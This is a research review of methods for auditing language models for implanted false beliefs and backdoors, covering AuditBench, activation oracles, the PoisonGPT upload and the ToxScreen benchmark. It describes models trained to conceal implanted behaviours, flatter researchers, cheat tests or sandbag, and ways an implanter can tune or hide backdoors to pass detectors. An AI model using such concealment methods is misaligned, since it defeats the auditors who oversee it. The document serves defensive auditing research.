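The internal, or white-box, tools were less successful. There were five:

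- a sparse autoencoder;
- the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer directly into words;
- an activation oracle, a second model that describes activations in sentences;
- two kinds of steering, one meant to make the model more honest and one meant to make it more likely to confess.

The table shows how their average success compared with chat alone, and how well scaffolded text completion did on the same models.

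| Implanted by | Concealed by | White-box tools, compared with chat alone | Scaffolded text completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDF | Supervised finetuning | 46.9%, up from 40.2% | 86.6% |
| SDF | KTO | 3.5 points lower | 82.6% |
| Demonstrations | Supervised finetuning | About the same (34%) | Modest gain |
| Demonstrations | KTO | 3.8 points lower | At most 2.1 points above chat alone |

The five white-box tools helped only with the easiest models, where the activation oracle and confession steering were the strongest. The logit lens and the sparse autoencoder helped little on any type of model. Honesty steering made results worse, with an overall success rate of only 22.3%.

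Questioning also failed on the hardest models, which were trained on demonstrations, with KTO used to conceal what they had learned. On these models, nine of the twelve additional tools did worse than chat alone, and none did much better. The average success rate across tools was 22.2%.

AuditBench is good evidence that auditors should question the model, but the comparison wasn't quite even. The agent's limit of 25,000 tokens didn't include what the tools returned, so a scaffolded tool gave it many additional questions and answers that didn't count toward the limit. The sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle, by contrast, read activations from a standard set of 50 generic prompts. An internal tool might do better if an equally active assistant chose its prompts. The results do show that additional questioning helped more than adding these particular internal tools.

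None of the white-box tools compared the suspect model with the original model. That may explain why these results differ from those of Minder and colleagues, whose agents did much better with the Activation Difference Lens than with 50 prompts. If so, looking inside the suspect model alone is much less useful than comparing it with the original.

The success rates may also overstate the agent's ability. Every model had an implanted behaviour and the agent could make ten guesses, so the rates don't show how often it would report an implanted behaviour in a model that had none.

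### Why useful evidence can fail to help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent reach the right answer, which they call the tool-to-agent gap.

In a successful case, the suspect model had learned to express scepticism about proposals to regulate AI, but only when discussing specific legislation. Although the model came from the easiest group, the agent with chat alone identified the behaviour in only one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent identified it in eight. The autoencoder showed features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias became clear.

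However, the agent did about as well without looking inside the model. It succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with the activation oracle, and in 15 of 16 each with scaffolded prefilling (starting the model's reply for it) and scaffolded text completion.

The sparse autoencoder also found a relevant active feature in a model that cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns only the answers the tests expect. The feature was labeled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The agents responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding, and never looked for this kind of cheating. The label identified the right subject, but the agents still had to think of the right hypothesis.

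An auditor of the cake model could easily have the same trouble. A feature for baking suggests a subject to ask about, but the auditor might ask for a chocolate cake recipe, see a reasonable list of ingredients and overlook the oven temperature.

Agents also neglected useful tools. In two thirds of the runs where they had text completion without scaffolding, they never used it. When they could write the start of the model's reply, they often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway.

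Other tools distracted the agents. A model steered toward honesty often reported faults it didn't have, and the agents spent their time on these false leads. Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated tool that tests models in many scenarios, were also a distraction. Agents given these summaries questioned the suspect model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and their overall success rate fell to 30.9%.

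Better investigators may close part of this gap. Haiku 4.5 is far behind the best models of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect scaffolding to matter less as agents become more capable. But a stronger agent would probably also ask better questions, so using one may not improve results with internal tools more than it improves results from questioning.

None of the white-box tools helped the agent find that one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The agent found this by having the model write the user's messages, which worked in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on synthetic documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on demonstrations. Both versions had also been trained to conceal the behavior through supervised finetuning. The model wrote messages from users who mentioned working at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how it treated users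 from different companies.

### Activation oracles

If agents have trouble interpreting lists of features, a tool that describes activations in plain language might be more useful. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations.

To use an oracle, the auditor runs the suspect model on a prompt and saves some of its activations. The auditor then gives the oracle a question with one placeholder token for each saved activation, such as "? ? ? What is this person's favourite food?" After the oracle's second layer, the saved activation $v_i$ is added to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at the matching placeholder:

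$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The formula keeps the direction of $v_i$ but rescales it to the length of $h_i$, so activations of different sizes have a comparable influence. The oracle then generates its answer as usual.

Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about the system prompt a model received, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words just before or after the activations it is given. All the activations came from the original model. They then applied the oracles to finetuned versions of that model without training the oracles further.

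The first tests of the oracles used models that keep secrets. Some of these models help the user guess a word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. In another test, models followed hidden instructions that they had learned not to reveal, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the earlier methods. On two of the three kinds of secret, the oracle matched or beat the best questioning method.

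A test called PersonaQA is closer to finding implanted facts. The researchers invented 100 people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game, and trained models on 500 biographies and interviews for each person. They gave a model the sentence "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for one of her attributes. The oracle was right about 14% of the time for the open models, compared with about 5% for a model without oracle training. It was right 35% of the time for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

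The finetuned open models answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly, so an auditor who knows which person to ask about would do far better to ask the model than to use the oracle. The comparison is a little unfair to the oracle, because the models did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions. Their activations may therefore not have represented the facts in a form that any tool could read reliably.

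In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) list made-up details and vague answers among the main problems with oracles. They also warn that an oracle can reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that, in which case the auditor learns nothing that reading the text wouldn't reveal.

Better training data, activations from more layers and a stronger signal raised the oracles' score on the researchers' own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The researchers still describe the gains in capability as marginal, and the improved oracles still frequently invent details.

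Repeating a question is an easy way to catch made-up answers. On the secret-word test, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time when it read a single token. Bauer and colleagues then asked each question ten times and accepted an answer only if at least eight of the ten responses agreed. This left answers for 19.4% of the cases, and 94.3% of them were right. An auditor would probably find this smaller set of reliable leads more useful than a larger set of doubtful ones.

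Some earlier reports of failure were also too pessimistic. On a test for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), an oracle scored no better than chance because it nearly always answered "no". But the relative probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no" separated the cases fairly well (AUROC 0.83).

### Reading the hidden objective without the training data

An oracle answers the question it receives, so an investigator who doesn't know what to ask the suspect model may not know what to ask the oracle either. Natural language autoencoders avoid this problem because they describe an activation without needing a question.

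The method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues uses two language models. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\right], \qquad z \sim V(h)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $V$ is the model that writes the description $z$, and $R$ is the model that rebuilds the activation. A good description has to capture what distinguishes this activation from others. The formula doesn't require readable text, so the researchers start by training both models on ordinary summaries, and they use a penalty to discourage $V$ from drifting into gibberish.

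Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of its method on the auditing game with the invented Oxford study. The autoencoder was trained only on generic text, without the synthetic documents, but both of its models began as copies of the suspect model and so inherited what it had learned. The auditing agents had no access to the training data. Those with the autoencoder found the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of runs, while those without it succeeded in less than 3%, even when they had other interpretability tools.

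In a typical successful audit, the agent got the model to show one of its habits, such as adding chocolate to a recipe. It then read descriptions of the activations behind that reply and found references to something like "known reward model biases". Some descriptions mentioned the Oxford study even when the prompt was generic. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same generic text found features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

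This is the best evidence so far that looking inside a model can reveal an implanted belief to someone who has neither the original model nor the training data. But the agents still failed in at least 85% of runs. The tool also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits they found. Questioning the model was enough to find the habits, and the descriptions mainly helped explain them.

When agents did have training data, the autoencoder helped only some of them. Agents that could search only the pretraining data often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once, and the autoencoder gave them no benefit. It did help agents that could also search the later training data. These agents did worse than the first group because they expected the problem to come from the later stage and spent most of their time there.

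In this experiment, finding the belief behind the model's habits depended on knowing which layer to examine. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the autoencoder on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier researchers had located a feature for reward-model bias. The output of autoencoders trained on a layer two thirds of the way through often mentioned particular habits but never reward models.

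An auditor with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to examine. They could try several, but that would take a lot of computation, since the main stage of training one autoencoder for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The layer used was a good place to read the belief, but nobody showed that it was where training had changed the weights.

The descriptions are more reliable about themes than about details. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the method on a text about Korean historical records, it identified the subject correctly but also named a source the text didn't mention. This weakness is serious for false facts, because an auditor could not safely accept a detail such as an oven temperature from a single description. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

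Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that methods that translate activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. But the interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Lindsey also argues against relying on questioning alone, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning and their text may become a poorer guide to what they are doing. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an auditing game in which investigators who could only question the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

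### How the test models affect the results

Researchers have to build the models they use in these tests, and how they build them can make a tool look better or worse than it is. Narrow training can make a tool look better by leaving an unrealistically obvious trace, as it did in the cake-baking models examined with the Activation Difference Lens. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that careless training can also make a tool look worse.

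Wang, Bau and Wallace re-examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as when to recommend buying a car. The original training used only "yes" and "no" as answers. It taught the rule but damaged the models' ability to converse, and one model gave no reasons when asked to explain its decision. The three researchers restored much of that ability by retraining the models with a method that compares preferred and rejected replies.

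They then tested nine interpretability tools on both versions. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general knowledge and conversation had recovered most. In a separate set of 19 models with harmless quirks, it also worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). These are correlations, so something other than the damage may have made the activations harder to read. But damage to the test model could partly explain a poor result for the logit lens.

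This kind of damage also biases the comparison against questioning, because an auditor can't learn much from a model that can no longer explain its own behavior. A comparison between questioning and internal tools is therefore most convincing when the result holds across models trained in several ways. In AuditBench, the scaffolded questioning tools had the highest overall scores, but they had almost no lead on models trained on demonstrations and then with KTO.

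### Behaviours and false facts

Most of these tests are about behaviours and secrets, not false facts. All 14 behaviours in AuditBench are things a model does, such as flattering users or inventing citations. The invented Oxford study does involve an implanted false belief, but the investigators were looking for a hidden motive. PersonaQA tests facts, but the prompt to the oracle specified which person and which attribute to report.

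A model with a false belief usually does not hide it. If someone asks the cake model for the right oven temperature, it will answer 450°F, but an auditor first has to think of asking about cakes. Steering a model toward honesty, or starting its response with the first words of a confession, is meant for models that withhold information and would probably be of little use here.

Scaffolded text completion looks more promising. It worked best on models trained with synthetic documents, and a model that continues raw text may reproduce some of what those documents claimed. If an auditor tries enough varied openings, one might lead the model to write about baking. However, Slocum and colleagues put a marker at the start of each synthetic document, and this might stop a model from reproducing the documents when an auditor supplies an opening without the marker. None of these studies tested that.

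None of these tests gave investigators causal tracing, either. Tracing would be hard to use for a blind search because it starts from a particular prompt and answer. An auditor would first have to ask about the oven temperature, or the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid, and notice that the answer was wrong. Tracing could then help investigate where that answer came from, but the auditor would already have found the false belief by asking questions.

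## What a reliable flag would require when a model's history is unknown

In 2023 the company Mithril Security put an edited copy of GPT-J on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The original comes from the research group EleutherAI, and the copy appeared under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe using ROME to change one fact, with "first man who landed on the moon" as the subject and "Yuri Gagarin" as the new object. When asked who first set foot on the moon, the edited model named Gagarin. People who downloaded it had the weights but no reliable record of their history.

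### How much PoisonGPT proves

The upload was real, but it was a demonstration rather than an attack. According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), people downloaded the model over 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it. The model's page warned that it was not from the real EleutherAI and was for research only, though it didn't mention the false fact. Huynh told Vice that the people who downloaded the model probably knew about the edit. Mithril Security was advertising a product that certifies how a model was trained, so it had a commercial reason to make the danger look large.

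Huynh and Hardouin argued that benchmarks can hardly detect such an edit, because the edited and original models differed by only 0.1% in accuracy on ToxiGen. But ToxiGen tests toxic language, so changing one fact about the moon would not be expected to affect the score. The result is not evidence about tests designed to find edits, which would probably detect PoisonGPT easily. ROME edits to GPT-J make the columns of the altered matrix noticeably more alike, and anyone who guessed that the model was a copy of GPT-J could subtract the original's public weights to find the change.

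Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on the dangers of model editing, describe a harder case. Someone finetunes a public model to summarise news articles, which it then does better, but also edits in a few falsehoods and publishes the model with a description that mentions only the finetuning. Subtracting the original model would now show changes throughout the network, which the uploader could attribute to the finetuning. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues point out that sites like Hugging Face don't check whether the training an uploader describes is the only change made to the model. Users who notice a false answer may also mistake it for an ordinary AI error.

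The paper makes a good case that editing a model would take little time. With MEND, editing ten facts into a Llama model with 7 billion parameters takes less than seven seconds once the auxiliary network is trained, and MEMIT takes almost 170 seconds. The paper's evidence of misuse comes entirely from research experiments, so it doesn't show how often people misuse editing in practice. It calls edits "stealthy" in the sense that they leave unrelated knowledge and general abilities intact, which is a weaker claim than saying that a test designed to find the edits would miss them.

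### What the auditor does not have

An auditor of the news model lacks four things that published detection methods often assume.

One requirement is the original model. Li, Song and colleagues (2024) say in *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models* that it is trivial to establish that someone edited a model when the original weights are available. This is true only if the model is supposed to be an exact copy of the original.

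The auditor also doesn't know the implanting method. A test that works on ROME may fail on AlphaEdit, which is much harder to trace. The classifiers in *Has this Fact been Edited?* were tested only on methods included in their training data.

The auditor also has no list of suspect facts. Researchers have tended to leave the task of finding them to other researchers. Jiang and colleagues leave it to an earlier detection step, but two of the three detection papers they cite for that step, *Has this Fact been Edited?* and the paper by Li and colleagues, start from a set of candidate facts that someone has already chosen.

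Finally, the auditor doesn't know which changes were legitimate. Youssef and colleagues suggest in a position paper that hosting sites award a badge to publishers who disclose their edits. This would help auditors set aside the changes that honest publishers declare. But a dishonest publisher could declare its harmless edits and leave out a harmful one.

### False, late and malicious beliefs

An auditor might want to find beliefs that are false, beliefs that entered the model late, or beliefs that someone added in bad faith. A single belief can have any one of these properties without the others:

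- A model that has never been edited repeats a popular misconception from web text. The belief is false, but it is neither late nor malicious.
- A developer updates the chancellor of Germany from Olaf Scholz to Friedrich Merz. The belief is late, true and added in good faith.
- A hospital finetunes a model on a handbook that is out of date. The belief is late and false, but nobody meant any harm.

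PoisonGPT shows that an auditor can learn little about motive from a model's weights. Huynh and Hardouin inserted a falsehood to publicise a risk, but a propagandist who ran the same code on the same model would have produced essentially the same weight matrix.

The table sets out what each kind of evidence can establish.

| Evidence | Is the belief false? | Was it added late? | Was it added maliciously? |
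|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a reliable reference work | Yes | No | No |
| Truth probe | Only whether the model treats it as true | No | No |
| Mark of a direct edit in weights or activations | No | Yes | No |
| Recency probe | No | Weak evidence | No |
| Difference from the original model | No | Yes, if the original is genuine | No |
| Verified record of training and edits | No | Yes | Can show who made a change and whether they disclosed it |

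Most of the internal evidence concerns how late in training a model learned a belief. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that retraining on old data makes that data look recent, so the evidence can mislead even about timing. If the news articles used for finetuning repeated an old misconception, a recency probe might flag the misconception as a late addition.

Drawing a right answer out of a model that first gave a wrong one doesn't show that the model was edited, because the recovery prefixes of Baser and colleagues also bring out right answers in unedited models. In an unedited Llama 3, even the least effective prefix raised the share of correct answers from 52.8% to 62.9%. An auditor who treated every recovered answer as a sign of an edit would wrongly flag this model many times.

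Li and colleagues made the most direct attempt to separate harmful edits from benign ones. They edited four models with three methods and trained classifiers to sort facts into six classes: unedited, factual update, misinformation, offensive content, bias and misleading instructions. The classifiers' average F1 score was 0.745, and they warn that an error rate of about 25% is still a significant risk.

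These classes describe the content of an edit rather than anyone's intention, and the researchers took the benign updates and most of the harmful edits from different datasets. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising the kind of text. In one set of edits to Qwen2.5, a classifier using only the text scored 0.821, while the best of five classifiers using activations scored 0.767. In Llama 3.1, activations did better than text, at 0.842 against 0.771. With either method, a falsehood written like a routine update would be hard to classify correctly. The Gagarin edit, for example, is a plain statement about a historical event, with nothing offensive or biased in it.

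### Why most flags could be wrong

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms if tampering is rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of items that are tampered with, $d$ the share of those that the test catches, and $f$ the share of untampered items that it flags by mistake. The probability that a flag is right is

$$P(\text{tampered} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose an auditor checks 10,000 facts, one of which is implanted, using a test that catches 95% of implants and wrongly flags 1% of other facts. On average, the test produces 0.95 correct flags and about 100 false ones, so under 1% of its flags are correct. For half the flags to be correct, the test could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 of the other facts.

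A flag is more likely to be right when the test covers a whole model instead of a single fact, because tampered models are presumably a larger share of all models than implanted facts are of all facts. Suppose that one model in 100 is tampered with, and that the test catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Then about 15% of flagged models have been tampered with. If only one model in 1,000 is tampered with, this falls to under 2%. Nobody has a good estimate of the share of tampered models on public sites, so an auditor can't say with any confidence how likely it is that a flagged model has been tampered with.

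A flag that is right 15% of the time is still useful if following it up takes little work. It raises the probability of tampering from 1% to 15% for a model that is flagged, and lowers it to about 0.1% for a model that isn't. Auditors could sensibly use it to decide which models to examine first, but it would be a poor reason to remove someone's model from a public site or accuse them of planting lies.

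A second test can help a great deal. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, a model that fails both has about a 77% chance of having been tampered with. In practice the mistakes will often be related, because an unusual but legitimate finetune could disturb both the weights and the activations and so fail both tests.

Searching in many places also creates false alarms. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers. If an auditor tests the matrix in each layer with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the results are independent, more than a quarter of unedited models will have at least one layer flagged. An auditor who doesn't know which layer might have been edited therefore needs a stricter threshold, and will miss more of the weaker edits.

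### A trial with backdoors

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, July 2026) comes closer than most studies to an audit of a model with an unknown history. The team built about 800 models with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on some unwanted behaviour. The models have between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, and poisoned examples made up 1%, 5% or 10% of their finetuning data. The triggers include the single token "pls", longer phrases, words connected with Joe Biden, and prompts rewritten in Gen-Z slang. Depending on the model, the trigger makes it answer harmful requests, classify dangerous prompts as safe or write in a very negative tone.

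The hypothetical defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean version of the model, and doesn't know what the trigger is or whether there is one. Someone auditing a downloaded model is in a similar position, although an auditor looking for false beliefs usually doesn't know which belief to look for.

The simplest method was the most successful. The researchers inserted about 24,000 randomly chosen tokens, one at a time, into about 150 prompts and ranked them by how often each produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used gradients to search for a trigger never found the planted one, but they did find other strings that caused unwanted behaviour.

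The ranking succeeded, but Hughes and colleagues had added the planted trigger to the list of candidates themselves. An auditor could cover every single-token trigger by trying the whole vocabulary, but couldn't try every phrase. Ranking first also sometimes meant very little, because in one Qwen3 model 97% of random tokens changed the safety label just as the trigger did.

To remove such false leads, the researchers measured $\sigma_1$, which describes how strongly small changes in the input alter the effect of the model's weights on the behaviour. For each candidate $c$ they calculated

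$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt without } c)}$$

A planted trigger bypasses the mechanism that normally produces a behaviour such as refusal, so the ratio should be low. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the strings that just happened to work and retained nearly all of the planted triggers. Here, an internal measurement improved on a behavioural one. However, the description of the method sets the cut-off at 0.70, and the paper doesn't test either value on new models.

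One attack in the benchmark resembles an implanted belief more than the others do. The researchers trained models to speak negatively of Elon Musk whenever he came up, with no special token in the prompt. In the best version for each model size, the attack succeeded in 55% to 100% of relevant replies. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that a search over tokens can't find it unless the defender already suspects that Musk is the target. An auditor who hasn't thought to ask about cakes faces the same difficulty with the 450°F model.

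Some triggers did spread to related subjects, which would help an auditor. In one Llama model trained to respond to words for Joe Biden, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also worked, up to 97% of the time. If implanted beliefs spread similarly, a question about a related subject might be enough to reveal one. But the benchmark has no models with implanted false beliefs, so it can't be used to test this.

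Hughes and colleagues also tested whether backdoors are confined to a few removable components. Deleting half the attention heads cut the success rate of the attacks on refusals from about 21% to 10%, and deleting half the MLP layers cut it to 7%. The models kept about three quarters of their score on a general exam. For the attacks on tone, the same deletions reduced the backdoor and general ability by comparable amounts. They conclude that the tone backdoors are at least as widely distributed as general ability, so there would be no small set of components for an auditor to find.

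### The shift in TruthfulQA scores

Another result from the benchmark looks more useful for detecting unknown kinds of tampering. Adding a backdoor barely changed average scores on four standard tests, but it shifted accuracy on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions, by up to 10%. Attacks on refusals lowered accuracy, while attacks on tone raised it. Hughes and colleagues suggest that an abnormal TruthfulQA score can reveal tampering even when general ability looks intact.

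They measured the shift against a matched clean finetune, a second copy of the model trained on the same data without the poisoned examples. The defender in their scenario couldn't make one, because that requires having the training data and knowing which examples are poisoned. Without that clean copy, the auditor has only the model's score. A news summariser might do better or worse on TruthfulQA than its base model for many reasons, and tampering can move the score either way, so neither a high score nor a low one is suspicious in itself.

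To interpret a score, auditors need to know the range of scores among honest finetunes, which is missing. A ten-point shift would be striking if several hundred ordinary finetunes of one base model all scored within two points of each other, but it would mean nothing if they varied by ten points. Auditors need the same kind of baseline for another sign the researchers recommend, which is that random strings may provoke a poisoned model into misbehaviour unusually easily.

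### An implanter who knows the test

All of these figures come from models whose implanters weren't trying to pass the test. An implanter who is trying to pass can run any published test on their own copy before releasing it. Suppose, again for illustration, that a test catches 90% of tampered models and that its misses are independent. An implanter who makes ten versions then has a 65% chance that at least one passes, and can publish only that one. The measured detection rate no longer applies to the model the auditor sees, because the implanter chose it for passing the test.

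The implanter also chooses which belief to implant. Truth probes tend to miss plausible claims about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, and such a claim may serve a propagandist better than an absurd one. Legitimate changes can also make harmful edits harder to detect, and Li and colleagues assume that an attacker may mix in true updates to cause confusion.

Hiding a backdoor can weaken it and harm the model's general performance. Hughes and colleagues trained "ghost" backdoors, in which the model had to match its clean original in both internal activity and output whenever the trigger was absent. Attacks on tone often worked, succeeding about 68% of the time on average in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Attacks on refusals succeeded only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% under ordinary training. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the procedure destroyed the backdoor and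 roughly halved general performance. It also roughly doubled the computation required.

So concealment had serious drawbacks for one kind of behaviour and tolerable ones for another. But the researchers report only how well the ghost backdoors worked, not how often a detector missed them.

Auditors can make a test harder to evade by keeping part of it private, such as the questions or the threshold, and by combining tests that depend on different features of the model. Neither measure helps against a belief that leaves no unusual feature in the model.

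### Checksums and signed records

An auditor can detect some kinds of tampering without interpreting the model. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. If EleutherAI publishes the checksum of GPT-J, a user who compares it with PoisonGPT's will see that the files differ. This check catches edits made by any method, including AlphaEdit, and has practically no false alarms.

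A digital signature adds evidence of who published the file. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool that signs and verifies models of any format and size. The user has to state whose signature to expect, as the example commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show. The trick that PoisonGPT used could therefore still work. A user who thinks the group is called "EleuterAI" could check for that name and get a valid signature from an impostor.

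Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) says that signing helps detect tampering after training and confirms that a model is "exactly what was intended by its creators". The first claim is sound, but the second goes too far, because a signature confirms only that the file is the one the publisher signed. A false belief could enter the model before signing, through an employee's edit to the weights or invented documents in the training data, and every later signature check would still succeed. The uploader of the news summariser could also truthfully sign it as their own work.

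Catching tampering before release requires records of the training, made at the time. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry project on AI security, proposes tamper-proof records of a model's metadata. Ideally, such records would link the final weights to a particular starting model, dataset and training program, with no gap in which someone could have run ROME. An auditor can't usually establish this link afterwards by repeating the training. Huynh and Hardouin note that randomness in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to reproduce the same weights, and that trying would often cost too much.

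A complete record of the training data still doesn't guarantee that the data was true. For a model trained to believe that cakes should be baked at 450°F, the record would correctly list 40,000 documents about baking. But the auditor could then search those documents, which is far easier than searching the weights. Anthropic's auditing agents found the invented Oxford study almost at once when they could search the data that contained it.

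Records therefore help most with models whose publishers cooperate. If a model has no signature and no known history, the auditor can only use the tests described earlier, and nobody has measured their error rates on such models.

### An experiment that would measure reliability

Researchers could measure them by giving auditors a large collection of models, most of which nobody has tampered with. The collection would need to include all of the following.

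| Models | How to make them | What a flag for an implanted falsehood would be |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | Take published models as they are | False alarm |
| Ordinary finetunes | Train for chat, coding, medicine and so on | False alarm |
| Legitimate updates | Add true new facts by direct editing and by training on documents | False alarm |
| Honest mistakes | Train on data that contains accidental errors | Right about falsehood, wrong about intent |
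| Standard implants | Add false facts by the same methods as the true ones | Correct |
| Concealed implants | Have separate teams try to beat the tests | Correct |

The legitimate updates matter most. Slocum and colleagues used true implants as a control for their probes, and the same idea works for whole models. For each false claim, researchers would implant a comparable true one with the same method, number of documents and finetuning. If a test flags both equally often, it is detecting late changes, and its flags may be useful but aren't evidence of a false belief.

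Auditors would receive the weights and the uploader's description, which might be incomplete. They wouldn't get the original model, a list of suspect facts or the share of tampered models in the collection. They would fix their thresholds on one set of models before being tested on another, which would include some editing methods and model families missing from the first. For each model, they would report the probability of tampering, the claim they think was implanted and the layers they think were changed.

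The size of the collection depends on the base rate. If one model in 100 is tampered with and a test catches 90% of them, the false-alarm rate must be no higher than about 0.9% for at least half the flags to be right. To be 95% confident that the rate is this low, researchers would need to see no false alarms in about 330 untampered models. They would need roughly another 330 models with legitimate updates, since an average over both groups could hide a high rate in one of them. If they also tested 100 implants and caught 90, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. The three groups total about 760 models, before adding honest mistakes and concealed implants. *ToxScreen* has about 800, so an experiment of this size looks feasible.

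To test whether localization helps, the researchers would divide the auditors into groups with equal time and computation. One group would only question the models. Another could also use probes, tests of the weights and causal tracing. A third would get a related public model as a substitute for the original. Internal tools would be shown to help if the second group found implanted beliefs that the first group missed, at the same rate of false alarms. The researchers could also check whether tracing a false answer led to the edited layer.

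The teams making concealed implants would have access to the published tests and would have to report how strongly each model still held its false belief. Without that report, a team could defeat every auditor by implanting a belief so weak that it rarely affected the model's answers.
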